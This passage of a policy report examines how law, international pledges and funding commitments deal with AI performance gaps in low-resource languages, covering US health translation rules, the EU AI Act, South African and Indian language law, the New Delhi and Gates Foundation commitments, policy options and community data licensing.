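The lawyer Christina Nguyen writes in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026) that many health documents meet at least one of these conditions. In an emergency, a hospital can use the translation unchecked, but a translator must still review it as soon as practicable.

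The health department proposed the review requirement in 2022. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reported at the time that a study of Google Translate in emergency rooms had raised doubts about using machine translation there. Translation software has since improved, at least for widely spoken languages, but the rule applies equally to Spanish and Hmong. It was still in the regulations in July 2026. Section 1557 also covers unintentional discrimination, according to an explainer that the National Health Law Program updated in December 2025, so it is broader than what remains of Title VI at the Justice Department.

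The review requirement fits chatbots poorly. If a chatbot answers a patient directly in Hmong, there is no English original, and a hospital could argue that the chatbot isn't translating anything. The general duties of accuracy and meaningful access would still apply, but the duty to have a person check the answer might not. Nguyen considers the federal framework ambiguous about AI. Review also requires a qualified translator, and translators are likely to be scarcest in the languages where software makes the most mistakes.

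Some states rely on warnings instead. Texas requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI to patients, and California requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages that no person has reviewed. Warnings are easy to add, but a patient who can't read the English version can't find the error.

### Europe, South Africa and India

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not require AI systems to perform equally well even across the EU's 24 official languages. It mentions language mostly in rules about paperwork, such as the requirement that companies give authorities documents in a language those authorities can easily understand.

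Two articles of the EU AI Act could indirectly affect how well AI systems work in low-resource languages. Both apply to high-risk systems, including some that decide who gets public benefits. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to take account of the geographical and contextual setting in which people will use them. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a company selling a benefits system in Malta has to test it in Maltese.

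An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's template asks about its languages. But a developer could disclose that its model was trained on almost no Maltese and still comply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on language, but it binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law, not private companies directly.

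South Africa has 12 official languages, which its constitution says must enjoy "parity of esteem". The constitution also lets governments consider practicality and expense, and it requires the national government and each province to use at least two of the languages. The Use of Official Languages Act of 2012 raises the minimum to three for national departments. A department could therefore offer a chatbot in three languages and leave out Xitsonga, whose speakers already have trouble using the government's online services. The department would have to explain how it communicates with people who use other languages, but it could say that it uses translation software.

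India's constitution lets people submit a grievance to officials in any language used in the country or the state concerned, but doesn't promise a reply in that language. The data protection act of 2023, which the government is phasing in, requires companies that ask for consent to use personal data to offer the request in English and the 22 languages listed in the constitution. Santali speakers, for example, will have a right to read a chatbot's privacy notice in Santali, but neither the act nor the constitution requires the chatbot to answer well in that language.

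The official-language duties apply to governments, so they cover a ministry's chatbot but not a private company's. Legal challenges are therefore most promising in public services.

### Declarations and the New Delhi pledge

Two international declarations address language more directly, but neither is binding or sets a standard of quality. In its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO asks governments to promote access to AI with locally relevant content and respect for multilingualism, and warns that translation software and voice assistants could reduce the use of endangered languages. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making more digital services, software and school curricula available in diverse languages.

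Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments from India's AI summit in February 2026, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). They voluntarily pledged to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures.

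The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes the Indian ministry's description of the testing pledge, which refers to shared "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" and allows flexibility in the choice of tools and methods. The description names no languages and sets no minimum score, so a company could run a few new tests in Hindi and reasonably claim to have met the pledge. The pledge on usage statistics might be more useful, because if companies broke their figures down by language, researchers could see whether people who write in Yoruba or Khmer give up sooner than those who write in English.

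Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the pledge but worry that it will become a formality. They want independent researchers to be able to run tests without legal threats from the companies, and companies to publish detailed results periodically. They also want local experts to help write the test questions. A health test translated from English may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India, and so leave out questions Indian users are likely to ask. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on a test suite called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who know which terms people use and how long they want answers to be.

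Companies had started to build such tests before the summit. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presented expert-written questions about Indian culture in 12 languages. Because the questions differ for each language, OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages. Translating one set of questions into every language makes scores comparable but may miss what matters locally, so a pledge to measure language gaps needs both kinds of test.

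### The promise to reach 3.4 billion people

The largest commitment so far came on September 21, 2026, when 60 signatories set a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, African and Indian language groups, Senegal's digital ministry and the World Bank. Meta, which had signed the New Delhi pledge, and the main Chinese developers are not on the list.

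The signatories plan to work on open language data, tests that track progress, tools that any developer can use, and safe delivery that protects privacy and consent. They will design the coalition's structure and governance over the first year, which leaves about four years for most of the work.

The commitment has no budget of its own. Six days earlier, the foundation had committed $1 billion to equitable AI (Hindustan Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*, 2026). That money is for more than language, but even if all of it went to language work, it would come to about 30 cents for each of the 3.4 billion people.

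The signatories have not published a list of languages or explained what "able to use" means. On the loosest reading, they could declare success as soon as a chatbot replied in each language, however badly. A stricter test would need at least:

- a public list of languages and dialects, with the number of speakers of each
- a minimum success rate for real tasks
- spoken requests recorded on ordinary phones, with native speakers judging the answers
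- results from testers who don't work for the companies
- a count of the people who can afford and reach the service.

The last item could change the total considerably. Suppose a language has 10 million speakers, a voice assistant passes the test in dialects spoken by 7 million of them, and 4 million of those have a suitable phone and a connection. The service has then reached 4 million people. None of the four areas of work in the Gates Foundation's text covers phones or internet connections.

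A target that counts people also favours large languages. The four lowest classes in Joshi and colleagues' 2020 scheme happen to have 3.4 billion speakers in total, although the signatories don't explain the source of their own figure. Of the languages in those classes, 269 have 2.4 billion speakers between them, and the other 2,191 have 1 billion. If the coalition's languages are distributed similarly, it could get 70% of the way to its goal with about a ninth of them. That would be an enormous achievement, but speakers of the remaining languages would need a separate target by language to know whether anyone was working on theirs.

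### Choosing between policies

Governments and funders have several ways to narrow the gap, which differ in what they cost and in how much evidence supports them.

| Policy | Main cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data collection | Recording, transcription and fair pay | Strong: models improve with text in the language | Developers may not use the data |
| Published scores by language | Writing and checking the tests | Tests expose large gaps, but may not change what companies do | Companies can choose favourable tests |
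| Procurement rules | Testing, and perhaps fewer or higher bids | Little so far | Cover only what governments buy |
| Price adjustment | Subsidies, or higher prices for other users | Token counts show who would pay less | Answers don't improve |
| Support for local models | Computing power, staff and upkeep | Good for some languages | New general models can overtake them |

India has the largest public program, Bhashini. The government launched it in 2022, and it collects data and offers translation and speech tools for the 22 languages listed in the constitution. AI4Bharat, a lab in Chennai that works with the program, has recorded more than 7,000 hours of speech from about 16,000 people across the country. In Africa, the African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant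 covered the whole cost, the recordings cost around $240 an hour. The project averaged 500 hours per language, nearly three times what the researchers working on Ewe had.

Collecting data doesn't by itself lead people to write more in a language. One of the Carnegie India essays in Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues' collection argues that policy should start before data collection, with the people who produce and digitise text. For example, a government that publishes its laws, farming advice and schoolbooks in Chichewa immediately helps people who read the language, and the text can later be used to train models.

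Publishing scores costs little once good tests exist, and it could keep organisations from choosing a model only by its English scores. There is less reason to think publication alone will make companies improve their models, particularly in languages with few paying customers.

A ministry buying an AI service could require a minimum success rate in every language its citizens use, test the service on real requests, and withhold payment until it passes. A small country has little bargaining power with a large AI company, but several could share a test and buy together. For example, Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique could do this for Chichewa (called Nyanja in Zambia), which has many speakers in all three countries. The minimum has to be realistic, because if no bidder can meet it, the ministry may end up with no service or an English-only one.

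Under price adjustment, a company would charge for each request as if it had been written in English. Suppose 2% of its traffic, measured by content, is in languages that need five times as many tokens as English. For every 100 English-equivalent tokens, the company would process 98 + 2 × 5 = 108, so it would have to raise the price per English-equivalent token by 8% to earn the same revenue. Speakers of the affected languages would then pay about 78% less than before. This is affordable while they make up a small share of traffic.

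Support for local models can also fund better tokenizers, like Sarvam's. India subsidises computing power for its developers, and at the summit it announced a target of 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026. Few countries with low-resource languages could afford that, or the repeated retraining that a competitive model needs. For most, data and tests are a safer first investment, since both local and foreign developers can use them.

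### Who controls the data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, limits who may use the speech data it collects from the public. In 2018, it ran a ten-day campaign in which some 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language but did not release them for anyone to copy. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the data for the community and grants access to projects that benefit Māori. Its leaders did not want a large company to take the recordings and sell the language back to its speakers.

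Others use payment to share the benefits. Karya, an Indian non-profit that signed the September commitment, pays people at least $5 an hour to record and label data, far above the local minimum wage, and gives them royalties when it resells their work. In South Africa, lawyers at the University of Pretoria helped create the Nwulite Obodo licence. Its terms are easier for users in developing countries than for users elsewhere, who are expected to share the benefits.

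The case for open data is also strong. A student in Malawi can download an openly licensed dataset immediately, without negotiating terms, and independent researchers can check it for errors. Large developers are also more likely to include it in their next general model, and better general models have helped speakers of languages such as Yoruba a great deal. If every community negotiated its own terms, a company training on hundreds of languages might leave out the smallest ones.

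The September commitment calls for both open licences and data sovereignty, which can conflict for any one recording. A community that controls its data has to be able to refuse someone, but a standard open licence lets anyone copy the data, often for profit, and can't be withdrawn from people who already have it. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research, a group of companies, academics and non-profits, has the same difficulty. *Introducing CLEAR* (2026), from LILT, a translation company that helped found the coalition, describes communities as the main decision-makers about data in their languages, and also announces plans for open-access collections of that data.

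A coalition could reduce the conflict by setting different access rules for different material. It could make government documents, dictionaries and newly commissioned farming questions open from the start, paying the writers and telling them how companies may use their work. Ceremonial stories and recordings of identifiable elders could stay with the community. Keeping test questions private has the added benefit of stopping them from leaking into training data.

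Communities need to settle the terms, whatever they are, before the first release. They can refuse to provide new recordings at any time, but developers cannot reliably remove what a finished model has already learned from earlier ones.
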